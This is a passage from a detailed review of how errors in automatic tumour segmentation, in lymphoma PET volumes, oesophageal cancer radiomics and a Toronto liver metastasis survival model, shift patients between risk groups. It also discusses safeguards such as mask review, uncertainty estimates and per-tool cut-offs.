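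The regional authority's Department of Digital Regulation has already approved the network at Rigshospitalet for supporting decisions about tumour volume and extracting measurements from scans. According to *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, EU law lets a hospital use a medical device it has made itself without the usual conformity assessment if it meets safety and quality standards, uses the device only in-house, and has no equivalent product on the market. The approval covers measuring volume, but Kovacs and colleagues still describe the network's clinical use for predicting relapse as exploratory.

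## Lymphoma tumour volume and the cut-off for high risk

Tumour volume is one of seven predictors in the Copenhagen model. In lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells called lymphocytes, many studies use tumour volume alone and count every patient above a single cut-off as high risk. A change in how a hospital measures volume can therefore change who is in the high-risk group, with no other predictors to reduce the effect.

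Most of the evidence concerns diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, the most common aggressive lymphoma. The standard treatment, R-CHOP, combines chemotherapy with an antibody and a steroid. According to *Prognostic Value of Multiple Manual Segmentation Methods for Diffuse Large B-Cell Lymphoma* (2025), it brings complete remission in over 75% of patients with advanced disease, but it fails in 10–15% of patients and another 20–25% relapse. Doctors would like to identify these patients before treatment and offer them a stronger therapy.

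Lymphoma is often in many places at once, so researchers add up the volumes of all the lesions that take up the PET tracer to get the total metabolic tumour volume (TMTV). TMTV predicts outcome partly because it measures the amount of tumour, which stage does not. In the REMARC trial, described below, 70% of patients had stage IV disease, yet expert-measured volumes across the trial ranged from 2 to 3,833 cm³. More tumour also means more cells to kill, and probably a greater chance that some of them resist the drugs. Risk rises gradually with volume, but studies look for a cut-off because choosing between two treatments is a yes-or-no decision.

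### Two cut-offs in the REMARC trial

*Deep-Learning 18F-FDG Uptake Classification Enables Total Metabolic Tumor Volume Estimation* (Capobianco, Meignan and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic and expert volumes in 280 patients from REMARC, a trial of follow-on treatment for older patients who had responded to R-CHOP. For the expert volumes, software marked the bright regions on each scan, then a physician kept those that were lymphoma and added any that the software missed. The automatic method, a Siemens prototype, also marked bright regions, but a neural network classified each as lymphoma or normal uptake, for example in the bowel.

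For each set of volumes, the team chose the cut-off that best separated patients who progressed or died within four years from those who did not.

| | Expert volumes | Automatic volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 240 cm³ | 110 cm³ |
| Middle half of patients | 80 to 529 cm³ | 33 to 281 cm³ |
| Best cut-off | 242 cm³ | 171 cm³ |
| Hazard ratio, high against low volume | 2.6 (1.6 to 4.1) | 2.3 (1.5 to 3.6) |
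| Free of progression at four years, low volume | 83% | 79% |
| Free of progression at four years, high volume | 55% | 54% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The hazard ratios are close, but each comes from a cut-off fitted to its own volumes and to the outcomes of these same patients. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and it was lower for the automatic volumes. The rank correlation between the automatic and expert volumes was 0.76, which is low enough to explain most of the loss. If the expert volumes held all the prognostic information and the log volumes were normally distributed, this correlation would lower the AUC from 0.69 to about 0.65.

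### The expert cut-off on automatic volumes

If a hospital switched to the automatic method but kept the experts' cut-off of 242 cm³, it would classify fewer patients as high risk. Half of the REMARC patients have expert volumes above this cut-off. A quarter have automatic volumes above 281 cm³, and interpolating between the published quartiles gives an estimate of about 30% above 242 cm³. The high-risk group would therefore shrink from about 140 patients to about 85.

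The low-risk group would also include about 28 patients with automatic volumes between 171 and 242 cm³, who were in the high-risk group at the method's own cut-off. If they fared like the rest of that group, the share of low-risk patients free of progression at four years would fall from 79% to about 75%. A doctor relying on the expert results would tell low-risk patients that their chance was 83%. A study comparing the two groups might not reveal the problem, because the remaining high-risk patients would still do much worse and the survival curves would still separate.

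A lower cut-off would only partly correct for the algorithm's errors. It would correct for them fully if the algorithm underestimated every volume by the same percentage, because the ranking of patients would not change. The automatic median was 46% of the expert median, so a uniform underestimate would have put the best automatic cut-off near 111 cm³ rather than the observed 171 cm³. Some of the gap may be chance, because the best cut-off is unstable in a sample with 86 events, but the errors also clearly differed from patient to patient.

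The rank correlation allows a rough estimate of how many patients this affects, again assuming normal log volumes. With a shared cut-off of 242 cm³, about 75 of the 280 patients would be in different risk groups depending on the method, and nearly nine in ten of these would move from high to low risk. With separate cut-offs of 242 and 171 cm³, about 65 would still be in different groups, but the moves would be less one-sided. Capobianco and colleagues don't report how many patients actually changed groups.

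### One cut-off in the PETAL trial

In *A convolutional neural network for fully automated total metabolic tumor volume delineation*, Nikulin, Hoberück and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with a shared cut-off. They trained nnU-Net on 1,192 scans from 716 patients with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, most of them from PETAL, a 47-centre trial. They used cross-validation, so the network that outlined a patient's tumours had not trained on that patient's scans.

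For 534 patients with a pre-treatment scan and follow-up data, the team searched the manual volumes for the cut-off that gave the smallest p-value, then applied it to both the manual and automatic volumes. Byun and colleagues give this cut-off as 210.2 cm³. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 3.5 with manual volumes and 3.7 with automatic ones. Only about 19 patients (3.6%) changed risk group when automatic volumes replaced manual ones.

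The study reports no confidence interval for the difference between the hazard ratios. Both ratios are probably too high, because picking the smallest p-value from many possible cut-offs favours whichever cut-off happens to suit these patients. This problem affects the 3.6% less, because that figure doesn't depend on patients' outcomes once the cut-off is fixed. It is much lower than the roughly 27% that the same test would probably have given in REMARC.

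### Why PETAL agreed and REMARC did not

The clearest difference is in the training data. The PETAL network was trained on outlines drawn by the same physician and physicist who drew the reference outlines. The network in the REMARC study was trained on other patients, who had several kinds of lymphoma or lung cancer. Their scans came from only two scanner models, while REMARC's scans came from 124 centres.

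Results from GOYA, another trial in large B-cell lymphoma, fall in between. In *Full automation of total metabolic tumor volume from FDG-PET/CT in DLBCL*, Jemaa, Paulson and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the trial's expert outlines and used it to measure tumour volume in 1,268 patients. The median automatic volume was still a fifth lower than the manual one, but the rank correlation between automatic and manual volumes was 0.96.

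| Patients | Source of the training outlines | Median, experts | Median, automatic | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMARC | Other patients | 240 cm³ | 110 cm³ | 0.73 |
| GOYA | Same trial | 347 cm³ | 279 cm³ | 0.88 |
| PETAL | Same trial | 79 cm³ | 79 cm³ | 0.92 |
| International benchmark, PETAL network | PETAL | 323 cm³ | 196 cm³ | 0.75 |

The PETAL medians are low because they include scans taken during treatment. The last row is the most informative because it compares the same network with reference outlines drawn by other people. The network's median volume there was 39% below the experts', and its Dice score was close to the one in REMARC. Judging by the published quartiles, the PETAL cut-off would class about 37 of these 60 scans as high risk using the expert volumes and about 29 using the automatic ones.

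Results from a simpler network support the same conclusion. *18F-FDG PET Maximum-Intensity Projections and Artificial Intelligence* describes a network that outlines lymphoma on two flat projections of the PET scan and was trained on the REMARC experts' outlines. Its measure of tumour burden had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the expert volumes in REMARC, higher than the Siemens prototype's, which used the full three-dimensional scan. In a separate trial the correlation fell to 0.752.

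The team also used the network to make the PETAL reference outlines. They trained an early version on a small part of the data, used it to draft outlines for further scans, corrected the drafts and trained it again. As with the Pennsylvania glioblastoma masks, any error that the experts overlooked is in both the reference and the automatic outlines. Nikulin and colleagues don't expect the effect to be large, but they can't rule it out.

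#### Different rules for what counts

In REMARC, the automatic method drew the border of a lesion at 42% of peak uptake and the experts drew it at 41%, so most of the missing volume probably came from lesions that the automatic method left out. In the typical patient, 96% of the volume it marked was also in the expert outline, but it found only 62% of the expert volume. It excluded lesions with a peak uptake below about 3.6 on average, and any region smaller than 2 cm³. The network then wrongly rejected a fifth of the remaining lymphoma regions.

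In PETAL, the experts included every lesion they considered lymphoma, however small or faint, and adjusted the border to each lesion. The benchmark experts started from a fixed uptake value of 4 and a minimum size of 3 cm³. A fixed threshold can give a much larger outline than a percentage of the peak, as Pirson and colleagues found in head and neck tumours. That may be why the PETAL network's total volumes on the benchmark were smaller than the experts', even though it marked 490 lesions below 1 cm³ and they marked 169.

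A physician who hadn't helped to draw the PETAL outlines rated both sets of benchmark outlines without knowing which was which, using the PETAL rule of including all lymphoma. Both sets averaged 3.68 out of 5, and each was better in 20 of the 60 scans, with 20 ties. Two sets of outlines can thus seem about equally good to an expert and still give median volumes of 323 and 196 cm³, so a cut-off found with one set of rules can't be expected to work with the other.

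#### A cut-off forgives large errors

The PETAL result also looks better because it counts an error only when the two volumes are on opposite sides of the cut-off, which changes the patient's risk group. If an algorithm measures 900 cm³ in a patient with 2,000 cm³ of lymphoma, the patient stays in the high-risk group. Nikulin and colleagues make this point and warn that a model with several cut-offs would need more accurate volumes. The 3.6% is little evidence of how well the network measures volume in any one patient, and it could change with a different cut-off.

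### An attempt to fix the measurement

Published cut-offs for Hodgkin lymphoma, another main type, range from 89 to 268 cm³. In *International Benchmark for Total Metabolic Tumor Volume Measurement in Baseline 18F-FDG PET/CT*, Boellaard, Buvat and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce such differences by proposing a standard way of measuring TMTV and publishing 60 scans for testing it. The scans come from 20 patients with Hodgkin lymphoma, 20 with follicular lymphoma and 20 with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma. Twelve nuclear medicine experts measured 20 scans each, and every scan had three or four readers.

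The method has four steps:

1. Software selects every region with an uptake value of at least 4 and a volume of at least 3 cm³, and the reader removes normal uptake, such as the brain and bladder, with single clicks.
2. The reader removes the spleen and bone marrow if their uptake looks like a reaction to the disease.
3. The reader edits by hand any region in which tumour and normal uptake have merged.
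4. The reader may add smaller lesions with an uptake value of at least 4.

The readers agreed to within 10% or 10 cm³ in 52 of the 60 scans. The last three steps made almost no difference in 70% of scans. Two readers repeated their measurements in a second program and got identical volumes.

Most of the large disagreements concerned the spleen. It can take up the tracer uniformly because lymphoma has spread through it or because it is reacting to the disease, and the scan doesn't always show which. In one patient with large B-cell lymphoma, two readers measured 786 and 788 cm³ and the third measured 49 cm³. Drawing borders more accurately would not settle that case. The organisers suggest that future studies treat uniform uptake in the spleen as a separate predictor.

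The benchmark makes volumes reproducible, but they can still leave out some tumour. Nikulin and colleagues calculated how much volume is lost if small lesions are ignored. With a minimum lesion size of 3 cm³, the loss exceeded 120 cm³ in the worst affected scan, more than half of the PETAL cut-off. Whether including those small lesions improves the prediction of outcome is unknown. Hospitals that share a convention could still use each other's cut-offs, as long as they all leave out the same tumour.

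#### Automatic tools on the benchmark

In *Validation of an AI Method for Automated Lymphoma Metabolic Tumor Volume Segmentation*, Sadik, Larsson and colleagues (2026) tested a network from Swedish hospitals on the 60 scans. They had trained it on 1,500 scans, and a final step applied the benchmark's uptake threshold of 4 to its outlines. In 50 scans, its volume was within 10% or 10 cm³ of the reference, which was the median of the readers' volumes. The experts had also disagreed on four of the other ten. The table gives three of those four and the two worst failures.

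| Scan | Expert volumes | Automatic volume | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin 15 | 129, 275 and 282 cm³ | 279 cm³ | Spleen |
| Follicular 5 | 567, 1,650, 1,680 and 1,706 cm³ | 1,338 cm³ | Spleen |
| Large B-cell 16 | 509, 546 and 1,223 cm³ | 1,218 cm³ | Spleen |
| Follicular 8 | 413 cm³ (reference) | 34 cm³ | Network missed the main tumour areas |
| Large B-cell 7 | 199 cm³ (reference) | 11 cm³ | Network missed widespread bone lesions |

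Six of the ten scans with large differences were of follicular lymphoma, and only eight patients in the training set were recorded as having it.

These results also show that counting the patients who change risk group can miss large errors in tumour volume. At a cut-off of 210.2 cm³, only two of the ten patients change group (Hodgkin 15, by the benchmark's reference volume, and follicular 8). Each of the other 50 scans could change group only if its reference volume were between about 190 and 235 cm³. As few as 3% of patients might therefore change group, about the same share as in PETAL, even though the tool missed over 90% of the tumour in two people. The patient with 199 cm³ of lymphoma and an automatic volume of 11 cm³ counts as correctly classified at this cut-off but not at the 171 cm³ cut-off from REMARC.

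The same group tested the tool on 117 untreated patients in Gothenburg, each outlined by two physicians. In *Automated RECOMIA AI-based total metabolic tumor volume in lymphoma* (Sadik, Mörk and colleagues, 2026), the median difference between the two physicians' volumes was 26 cm³. In 85 patients (73%), at least one physician's volume was closer to the automatic volume than to the other physician's. This test is generous. A third physician of the same skill would pass it in 67% of patients, because the first two physicians' volumes would be the closest pair a third of the time, so the tool did about as well as another physician would.

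In a few patients, the tool's error was far larger than average. For one patient, the two physicians measured 2,417 and 2,231 cm³, but the tool measured 854 cm³, probably because it mistook widespread bone lesions for normal marrow activity. For another, the physicians disagreed with each other, measuring 2,789 and 1,103 cm³, and the tool measured 889 cm³. All of these volumes are far above every published cut-off mentioned here, so none of the errors would change a patient's risk group.

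#### A cut-off taken to a second hospital

Neither benchmark test used survival data, because the 60 scans were not meant for that. *MedNeXt-Based Automated Tumor Segmentation and TMTV Prognostication in Hodgkin Lymphoma PET Images* (2026) came closer to testing a cut-off as a clinic would use it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a network on 114 patients from one hospital in Nanjing and set the cut-off at those patients' median automatically measured tumour volume, 323.8 cm³. They then applied the network and the cut-off to 78 patients at another hospital with a different scanner.

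Patients above the cut-off in the second hospital had significantly more relapse or progression. Overall survival didn't differ significantly, but there were only 22 deaths in the two hospitals together. The typical volume error was 32%, and the outlines were least accurate in patients with little tumour. An error of that size can make a volume of 400 cm³ measure as 272 cm³, but the study doesn't report how many patients the automatic volumes put in a different risk group from the expert volumes. The team also chose the final version of the network by its Dice score on the second hospital's patients, so the test was not fully independent.

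The Nanjing cut-off is above the range of Hodgkin cut-offs that Boellaard and colleagues quote. New studies still derive their own cut-offs. In *Metabolic tumor volume and total lesion glycolysis for predicting prognosis*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 41% of peak uptake and chose the best cut-off for their 176 patients.

### Four outlines of the same oesophageal cancers

Before these networks, Parkinson, Foley and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of prognostic models developed using standardised image features*, showed how patients can move between risk groups while the groups look the same. They ran nine automatic PET segmentation methods on 472 patients with oesophageal cancer. A radiologist checked every outline, and the team dropped five methods that failed too often, the worst in 82.5% of patients. Four methods and 427 patients remained.

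For each method, the team fitted a new Cox model for survival, starting with age, stage, treatment and ten image features and removing whatever didn't help. Age, stage and treatment stayed in all four models, but the image features differed:

- With adaptive thresholding and with k-means clustering, no image feature remained, so the two models were identical.
- With Gaussian clustering, the model kept kurtosis and skewness, which describe the shape of the distribution of uptake values.
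- With the watershed method, it kept skewness and grey-level non-uniformity.

Skewness had a hazard ratio of 0.45 in one model and 1.96 in the other. The same feature of the same tumours appeared protective with one outline and harmful with the other, so it is doubtful that either result reflects biology.

The team then used each model to divide the patients into three risk groups of equal size. With every outlining method, median survival was 36 months in the low-risk group, 18 or 19 months in the middle group and 9 months in the high-risk group. Yet 73 patients (17.1%) were in a different group with the watershed model than with the Gaussian one, and only 329 of the 427 were in the same group with all four models. The Copenhagen study does not give a comparable count.

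Group survival was stable largely because the predictions depended mostly on age, stage and treatment. Four of the five rejected methods, including the one that failed in 82.5% of patients, also led to the model without image features, so even very poor outlines did no harm there. In lymphoma, outline errors can change a patient's risk group because the cut-off uses only tumour volume.

### The 2026 systematic review

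Thirteen of the 35 reports in the review by Byun and colleagues directly compared automatic and expert measurements. The studies used such different patients, scales and cut-offs that the reviewers didn't pool the hazard ratios.

They also assessed the risk of bias 62 times, once for each combination of outcome and patient group. They rated 50 of these as high risk for statistical analysis and reporting, often because researchers had chosen the cut-off using the outcomes of the same patients they then tested it on. They rated 37 as high risk for confounding, meaning another factor might explain the link with survival. In one lymphoma study of 102 patients, a volume above 200 cm³ had a hazard ratio of 4.58. After adjustment for other factors, the ratio was 2.23, with an interval from 0.70 to 7.12, so volume may have added no information beyond those factors.

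Some of the better evidence comes from a study of head and neck cancer rather than lymphoma. The researchers set the cut-off at the median manual volume of their main group and applied it unchanged to 142 patients elsewhere. The hazard ratio for death was 1.8 with manual volumes and 1.9 with automatic ones. Even these researchers did not estimate the uncertainty of that difference.

The reviewers searched only two main databases, used AI to help extract the data, and checked the results without repeating the extraction independently. They could therefore have missed a study or misread a number, but they are unlikely to have missed a large, well-designed test that settled the question. Byun and colleagues conclude that automatic volumes carry prognostic information in several cancers, but that nobody has shown that they are interchangeable with expert volumes or that using them to guide treatment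 improves outcomes.

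## An automated liver metastasis pipeline and how a wrong outline reaches a patient

A doctor who has seen the scan may notice that a lymphoma volume is far too small, but a risk score calculated from a hundred radiomic features is much harder to check because nobody knows roughly what it should be. Researchers in Toronto have built a system that produces such a score for colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, and they describe its mistakes in more detail than most teams do.

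Surgery is the only treatment that may cure these patients, but survival afterwards varies widely. The system predicts survival from an MRI scan taken before the operation. Its stated purpose is to avoid operations that wouldn't help and to tailor treatment to the patient.

*Live(r) Die*, a master's thesis from September 2025, first described the system. Alberb, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the same system in the paper *An Automated Radiomics Framework for Postoperative Survival Prediction in Colorectal Liver Metastases*. Both publications report identical survival results for the same 227 patients, so the paper is a revised version of the thesis and not an independent confirmation.

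### From MRI scan to risk score

Each patient had one MRI image before and one 20 minutes after an injection of gadoxetate, a contrast agent that working liver cells absorb. Metastases contain no such cells and appear as dark areas in a bright liver. The system then works in four steps:

1. A neural network outlines the liver, the spleen and the tumours on each image. Software deletes any "tumour" outside the liver and any smaller than 100 mm³, about 6 mm across. The network outlines the spleen as well because algorithms often confuse it with the liver.
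2. Software calculates 100 radiomic features for each tumour. It skips any whose longest diameter is no greater than that of the smallest 1% of training tumours.
3. Another network, called SurvAMINN, compresses the features and gives each tumour a risk score.
4. A formula combines the tumour scores into one score per image, and the system merges the scores from the two images.

A radiologist had outlined every metastasis at least 1 cm long, but had outlined the liver and spleen in only 20 patients, whom the team kept for testing. To get organ outlines for training, the team used a tool that turns a single click on an organ into a three-dimensional outline. They applied it to 20 other patients, trained a preliminary network on the results, and used that network to outline the organs in the remaining training patients.

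The formula in the last step is

η = log(exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + … + exp(ηₙ))

where η₁ to ηₙ are the scores of the patient's n tumours. In other words, the formula adds up the tumours' hazards. A patient with three tumours of relative hazard 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 has a total of 2.0. This method gave a C-index of 0.691, compared with 0.623 for using only the highest tumour score, 0.594 for the largest tumour and 0.556 for the average.

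### How good the masks and predictions were

The team tested the outlines on the 20 patients, who had 41 tumours between them.

| | Before contrast | After contrast | Both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice score, tumours | 0.54 | 0.70 | |
| Median Dice score, tumours | 0.65 | 0.78 | |
| Tumours found | 31 | 36 | |
| Tumours missed | 10 | 5 | |
| False tumours | 15 | 14 | |
| Loss of C-index with automatic masks | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

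The thesis reports mean Dice scores and the paper reports medians. Both give the same counts of found, missed and false tumours, so the paper's higher scores probably come from using medians rather than from better masks. A tumour counted as found if its mask had a Dice score of at least 0.1, so a 10 mL mask that shared only 1 mL with a 10 mL tumour would count.

With both images, the C-index was only 0.010 lower on automatic masks (0.691) than on the radiologist's (about 0.70), but the test seems to have been very small. The independent test group was the patients with DNA sequencing, 60 according to the main text and 47 according to the supplement. In the same analysis, the hazard ratio for an established clinical score has an interval from 0.74 to 1.85, which suggests about 18 deaths. A C-index based on so few deaths has a margin of error of more than 0.1 in either direction. Comparing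 two kinds of mask in the same patients is more precise, but this test could easily have missed a loss several times larger than 0.010.

The narrow interval for the system's own hazard ratio, 1.89 to 1.98, doesn't contradict this, because it reflects only variation between repeated training runs, as do Mulvany and colleagues' margins of error. Alberb and colleagues also don't state whether they retrained the survival network on automatic masks or tested a fixed network on them.

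The network found no tumour in five patients. The team left them out of the survival curves because there was nothing to score. If the test group had 47 to 60 patients, these five made up 8 to 11% of it.

### What the network mistook for a tumour

The radiologist who had drawn the reference masks went through the errors on the images taken after contrast and sorted the false tumours:

- 13 were single pixels or loose fragments at the border of a real tumour.
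- 7 were real metastases shorter than 1 cm, which the reference masks left out.
- 6 were harmless growths, namely three cysts and three haemangiomas (knots of blood vessels).
- 2 were surgical margins in a patient who had already had part of the liver removed.
- 1 was a widened bile duct.

These add up to 29, the number of false tumours before the software removed small objects, which cut the count to 14. Alberb and colleagues regard only the last three as truly false and estimate that more than 93% of the marked regions were correct. That is fair for judging whether the network marks real lesions, but a cyst in the tumour mask is also an error when predicting death from cancer. Counting the six harmless growths as errors lowers the figure to 43 of 52, or 83%.

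Alberb and colleagues expect the harmless growths to have little effect on the prediction because the most dangerous tumours dominate the sum. This is true only if the survival network gives a cyst a low score, which it could not have learned from the radiologist's masks because they contain no cysts. The thesis raises the same concern about regions outside the liver, to which a survival network not trained on them might assign a bad prognosis. Deleting everything outside the liver solves that problem, but cysts, surgical margins and bile ducts can also lie inside it.

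### From a surgical margin to a treatment decision

The patient with the surgical margins shows how such an error could reach the survival prediction. The network marked two regions along the edge of the old operation as tumours. The liver mask was excellent, with a Dice score of about 0.97, so the check for tumours outside the liver could not catch this error. A margin is long and thin, so it is more likely than a round cyst of the same volume to pass a size filter based on the longest diameter. Software would then calculate 100 features for each region. The shape features would describe a thin strip and the intensity features scar or fluid, but the survival network would process them like those of any tumour.

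Neither publication gives this patient's score, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the patient has one real metastasis with a relative hazard of 1.0, and the network assigns 0.5 to each of the two false regions. The total is 2.0, twice the correct value. A predicted three-year survival of 70% would fall to 49%, and with a cut-off at 1.5, the patient would move from the low-risk to the high-risk group. Combining this score with the one from the pre-contrast image would reduce the error only if the false regions were missing there.

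The patient was about to have a second liver operation. If the surgical team used the score for its stated purpose, a "high risk" result would count against operating. A scar from the previous operation could then lead the team to withhold the only treatment with a chance of cure.

Because the formula is a sum, a false tumour can only raise the patient's predicted hazard, whereas averaging the tumour scores could lower it. For example, adding a false tumour with a score of −1 to a real one with a score of 1 raises the predicted hazard by 14% with the sum but cuts it by 63% with averaging. A mask that splits one tumour into two can double the predicted hazard if both pieces are large enough to count and score as badly as the whole tumour.

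A missed tumour lowers the patient's risk score, which is the sum of the tumours' hazards. If three tumours have hazards of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 and the network misses the worst one, the score drops from 2.0 to 0.5. If it misses all three, the score is zero, the lowest possible risk. According to the thesis, the survival step treats patients without a predicted tumour as healthy, although every patient in the study was about to have liver metastases removed.

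Even with a perfect mask, the score would not be a good guide to whether to operate. All 227 patients had surgery, so the model was trained only on survival after an operation and cannot estimate how long the same patients would have lived without one. A patient with a poor predicted survival might still do much better with surgery than without it.

### Silent failure

A segmentation error is called a silent failure when nothing in the output reveals it. The survival network returns an ordinary-looking number whether its input comes from a metastasis or a scar. Unlike a missing blood test, a bad mask leaves no gap in the patient's data.

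Hospitals can't see such cases in published averages either. Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model*, trained a network on 474 patients from the HECKTOR 2022 data and tested it on 50 others. The median Dice score for the primary tumour was 0.766, close to the best results in the field. Yet in four of the 50 patients (8%), the mask didn't touch the primary tumour at all. The median for lymph nodes was 0.698, with five complete misses. The median for the primary tumour would be the same if the four missed tumours had scored 0.7. The misses do lower the mean, to 0.678, but many mediocre masks could produce the same mean.

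Networks can make errors on unusual anatomy as well as on small and faint tumours. The three clearest Toronto errors involved an earlier operation and a widened bile duct, which Alberb and colleagues think were rare in the training data. However, when Schanne and colleagues added artificial noise to the scans, accuracy fell more for large tumours than for small ones, perhaps because the noise broke the large tumours' masks into pieces.

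Using a network at a new hospital is another risk. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one hospital. The mean Dice score was 0.93 there and 0.89, 0.86, 0.68, 0.63 and 0.18 at five others. Two of the five used the same kind of receiver coil and the same magnetic field strength, but their scores were 0.89 and 0.63, so a hospital can't safely infer from its equipment that a network will work. The prostate is an easier target than most tumours, because every patient in such a study has one and it is always in the same place.

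Doctors may trust the result more than they should. Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, describe automation bias, the tendency to accept AI output without enough scrutiny, as well documented. They consider it a particular danger with outlines because these already look complete and plausible. They add that when programs run in sequence, an early error can grow, or a second error can hide it. The problem is probably worse with a survival score, because the doctor may see only the score.

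### Safeguards

Researchers have proposed several safeguards but tested few of them against patient outcomes. Retrospective studies have used outcomes to test setting separate cut-offs for each segmentation method and using many masks per patient. The tests of human review and automatic mask checking described below used reference masks or clinicians' opinions instead. None of these studies measured whether a safeguard changed patients' treatment or survival.

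#### Showing the mask to a clinician

The simplest safeguard is to display the mask next to the score. This would probably have worked for the surgical margins, since a surgeon who knew about the earlier operation would have recognised them. Even a line saying the software found three tumours would help if the radiologist's report lists one.

People don't judge masks consistently, however. Two experienced oncologists rated the masks of Schanne and colleagues on a five-point scale, and their agreement was only moderate (a weighted kappa of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One was systematically stricter about lymph nodes. Their ratings correlated with the Dice score at 0.67 for primary tumours and 0.5 for nodes. A visual check is also better at catching a mask on the wrong structure than a difference in drawing rules. The physician who rated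 the lymphoma benchmark did not penalise such differences.

Software can point the reviewer to the doubtful parts of a mask. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation* describes a test of this in prostate radiotherapy. The team trained ten versions of a network and coloured each voxel by how much the versions disagreed. The findings agreed with those of an earlier study, in which oncologists found maps of tumour probability intuitive and time-saving, and preferred them to a single outline. Buchner and colleagues call such displays a partial remedy for automation bias and warn that thorough checking takes time and so reduces the benefit of automatic outlines.

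#### Estimating mask quality without a reference

A hospital has no expert mask for new patients, so it can't calculate a Dice score. Several methods instead estimate which masks are likely to be bad, most often by comparing the outputs of multiple networks.

*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) describes a test on 126 organs and bones in CT and MRI scans. The team trained five versions of a network on different parts of the data and measured how often they disagreed within each structure. A structure with a Dice score below 0.7 counted as a failure. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement caught 75% of the failures for one type of network and 81% for another. The method can't flag a structure that the network missed entirely, because there is no mask in which to measure disagreement, and the two types of network had 75 and 88 such cases.

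For organs this is a minor gap, because software can flag any abdominal scan without a liver mask. An empty tumour mask, however, is sometimes correct. The five empty masks in Toronto would have been easy to catch, since everyone in the study had a known metastasis, but a check for empty masks would miss a case where the network found only two of three tumours.

Le, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, tested a way to detect bad tumour masks using only one network. The method replaces some of the network's internal statistics for a patient's scan, such as the average signal in each channel, with those from training scans, and measures how much the mask changes. A mask that changes a lot is suspect because it depends heavily on the look of the scan. They combined this measure with the network's own uncertainty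 and counted the worst fifth of masks as failures. Reviewing 20% of the patients caught 67% of the failures on average, compared with 65% for disagreement among three networks. At that rate, if 20 of 100 patients had bad masks, a radiologist reviewing 20 patients would find about 13 of them, and the other seven masks would go on to the survival model. Le and colleagues chose the combination on the same data they used to test it, so it may do less well elsewhere.

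In *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026), Biswas, Yang and colleagues trained the same network five times on the same scans, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Disagreement between the five versions was significantly better at revealing false lesions than missed ones. Giving the disagreement map to a new network as an extra input reduced the missed volume by about a third but more than doubled the falsely marked volume. A model that adds up tumour hazards could then produce scores that are too high instead of too low.

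Checking for failures also takes staff time. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) cites a network that checked outlines of the fetal brain and caught 74% of the failures, but 45% of the outlines it flagged were fine. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) objects that most methods produce a score or a ranking without specifying how much of an image a reviewer should see or what share of errors would then go unseen.

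The way researchers test these methods can make them look better than they are. Joham and colleagues ranked all the prostate scans from the five outside hospitals together, then ranked each hospital's scans separately. Some methods did better in the combined ranking only because they detected which scans came from the difficult hospitals. A hospital using the software needs a method that can tell good masks from bad ones among its own patients.

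#### Running several masks through the model

Software can calculate the survival score from several plausible masks and report the spread, instead of estimating whether a mask is good. Suppose five networks outline the scan of the patient with the surgical margins, and two of them mark the margins as tumour. The relative hazard would be 1.0 for three masks and 2.0 for the other two. A doctor would see that the risk group depends on a disputed region and could look at it. If all five networks marked the margins, the five scores would agree but be wrong. Biswas and colleagues give an example where four of their five versions marked the same false lesions.

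The lung study by Zhovannik and colleagues tested this approach on individual risk groups, but its masks included no missed or false tumours.

*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating the uncertainty of neural networks that predict tumour control and side effects after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The estimates matched the accuracy of the predictions well when they came from several separately trained networks, or from repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. The AUC was 0.72 to 0.73 with every method, so measuring the uncertainty did not reduce accuracy. But these estimates cover only the outcome model's uncertainty, which can be very low even when the model is given the wrong part of the scan.

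Others are working on the link between mask and score:

- *SARFA* (2026) describes a network that produces several masks whose radiomic features resemble those of expert masks.
- *ConRad* (2026) describes a way to put an interval around a radiomic feature calculated from an automatic mask, with a guarantee that the interval contains the correct value in a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Such guarantees hold for patients like those used to set up the method, so they may fail at a new hospital.
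- *A CUBS-Compatible Ultrasound Morphology and Uncertainty-Aware Baseline for Carotid Intima-Media Segmentation* (2026) comes closest to carrying the uncertainty all the way through. Its network produces a new outline and a new risk prediction on each of several runs, but the work is preliminary and concerns artery walls, not cancer.

#### Refusing to give a score

If a mask looks unreliable, the software can withhold the score. Researchers already do this informally. The Milan lung team removed patients with poor masks, and the Toronto team left out the five patients who had no mask. In a clinic, "no result" must be clearly distinct from "low risk", and the patient needs another assessment, such as one based on stage and blood tests.

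If the software refuses some patients, its published accuracy describes only the easier ones. It may also refuse good masks. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* shows a pelvic scan on which the network outlined the rectum correctly but with high uncertainty. Developers should therefore report how many patients were refused and how those patients fared. If most of them had small or unusual tumours, the system would give no help with those cases.

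#### Resetting the cut-off for each segmentation tool

The REMARC trial showed that a new kind of mask can need a new cut-off. A software update can also require one. If a new version of the Toronto network stopped marking cysts, some patients' scores would fall, and the old cut-off would put fewer people in the high-risk group.

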